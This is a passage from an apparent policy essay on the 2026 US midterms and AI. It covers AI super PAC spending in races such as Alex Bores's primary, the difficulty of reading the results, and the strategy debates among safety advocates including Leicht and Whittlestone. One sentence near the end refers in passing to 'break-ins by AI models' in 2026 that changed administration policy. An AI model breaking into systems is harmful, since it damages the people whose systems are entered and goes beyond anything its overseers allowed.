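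Their most expensive fight was over a single Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped keep a co-author of a safety law out of Congress, but it didn't replace him with an opponent of such laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores still credited all this money with drawing attention to AI when he spoke to the news site The Intercept.

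The AI networks were more cautious after the primaries. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount in those races went to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the count. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

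The 2026 midterm results do not clearly show that voters rejected the AI industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape key races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But most of this money came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. The losses also look much like those of an ordinary bad year for Republicans, because most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including some backed by Public First.

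Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the result. A better test would compare candidates from the same party, in similar districts, who disagreed about AI.

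The election results show that opposing data centres was a safe position almost everywhere, and that the industry's money couldn't protect its candidates from a national swing. They can't show that voters punished anyone for repealing Biden's order or for trying to override state laws.

Politicians' beliefs about the election may matter more than voters' intentions. The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, who lost, and the Pennsylvania governor, Josh Shapiro, who won, both became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. White argues that the cryptocurrency lobby's power depended on lawmakers being afraid of it, and that they now have much less reason to be. The same is probably true of the AI networks. If legislators expect to survive an industry campaign against them, they will be more willing to defend a safety law, even if few of their voters have heard of it. *What the Blue Wave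 Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) describes a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the vote, which may mean that investors also expected tougher regulation. But legislators' greater willingness to defend safety laws lasts only until another election changes their view of the political risk.

### What people who worked on these gains now think

Several people who helped design or promote the early gains have written about why some of those gains failed. They know things that polls can't measure, such as which arguments persuaded a minister. They also have reputations and past choices to defend, so their accounts are best read as testimony from people with a stake in the story.

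*Have we already lost?* is by someone who helped to write an early post proposing that companies tie AI development to tests for dangerous capabilities. The post's writers expected companies to halt development if the tests found real danger. In April 2026, *Have we already lost?* judged that voluntary promises made by one company at a time were unlikely to hold, because most companies had adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's and Anthropic had then loosened its own. It also estimated that Anthropic now employs most of the AI safety field's talent, weighted by skill, whereas in 2024 it had only the largest single share. If that estimate is right, a serious mistake by Anthropic could cause many supposedly separate safety efforts to fail together.

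The author still answers no to the title's question. The reasons for hope include better results than expected from practical alignment work, a greater chance that Anthropic will take and keep the lead, more influence for governments outside the United States, and a public that is very sceptical of AI. This suggests giving priority to Anthropic's lead, on the premise that a careful company with time to spare will use it for safety. The best objection is that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of competition, and a company can always feel that its lead is too small. Its six-week delay in November is some evidence against this objection. Commenters also thought the author had exaggerated the field's dependence on Anthropic, especially in policy and forecasting, where many independent groups work.

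In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit of early 2025, Leicht looks for a political cause. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, and safety advocates were often the first experts to explain it to them. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who founded the first AI safety institute and hosted the first summit. Leicht argues that this can't happen again, because politicians now think they understand AI and can easily find out which side an expert took on California's SB 1047.

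Leicht had already noticed that people support safety rules when a pollster asks about them but don't mention them when asked what matters most. A cause can do without public pressure if a major party adopts it, since that party will eventually return to power and its opponents can rarely undo everything it passes. But in early 2025 AI safety was associated with the Democrats closely enough to attract retaliation, and the Democrats cared too little about it to defend it. Quiet bipartisan deals were another option, but these work only for policies that require little political capital, and many safety policies require a lot.

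Leicht would therefore first decide which of the 2023 demands to give up, and would change the movement's name only after changing its agenda. He would also save political capital by avoiding quick wins, such as state laws and alliances with opponents of data centres. He thinks such wins do little to restrain the leading developers while making lasting enemies.

The strongest objection to this is California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed later in 2025. It gave Congress a model for national rules and the law's supporters something to bargain with. If advocates had followed Leicht's advice, they might have had neither. Leicht could reply that the retaliation also came, in Trump's order against state AI laws, and that nobody knows what a quieter strategy would have achieved. He also warned that AI might go well until it went catastrophically wrong, leaving no smaller accidents to change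 politicians' minds. That fear was reasonable, but in 2026 Mythos and the break-ins by AI models did change the administration's policy.

Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is less worried about finding a new agenda because she expects political interest to rise and fall. She recommends preparing proposals for the next rise, making better arguments to politicians and the public, and finding policies that reduce AI risk while genuinely serving another goal. For example, using AI to develop vaccines would appeal to a government that wants growth and would also help against engineered diseases. Government testing teams can help a country spot useful technology as well as threats. Ideally, she would have different organisations pursue these approaches at the same time.

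When an institution serves both safety and another goal, a government may keep the other goal and drop safety. The American testing centre survived partly because it could help with competition against China, and its published evaluations now focus on Chinese models. Whittlestone insists that the second purpose be genuine, but a genuine purpose can still crowd out safety. The second purpose does at least keep the staff employed and in practice. An institute that has spent a year testing Chinese models for hacking ability can quickly switch to testing an American model, which it couldn't do if it had closed on principle.
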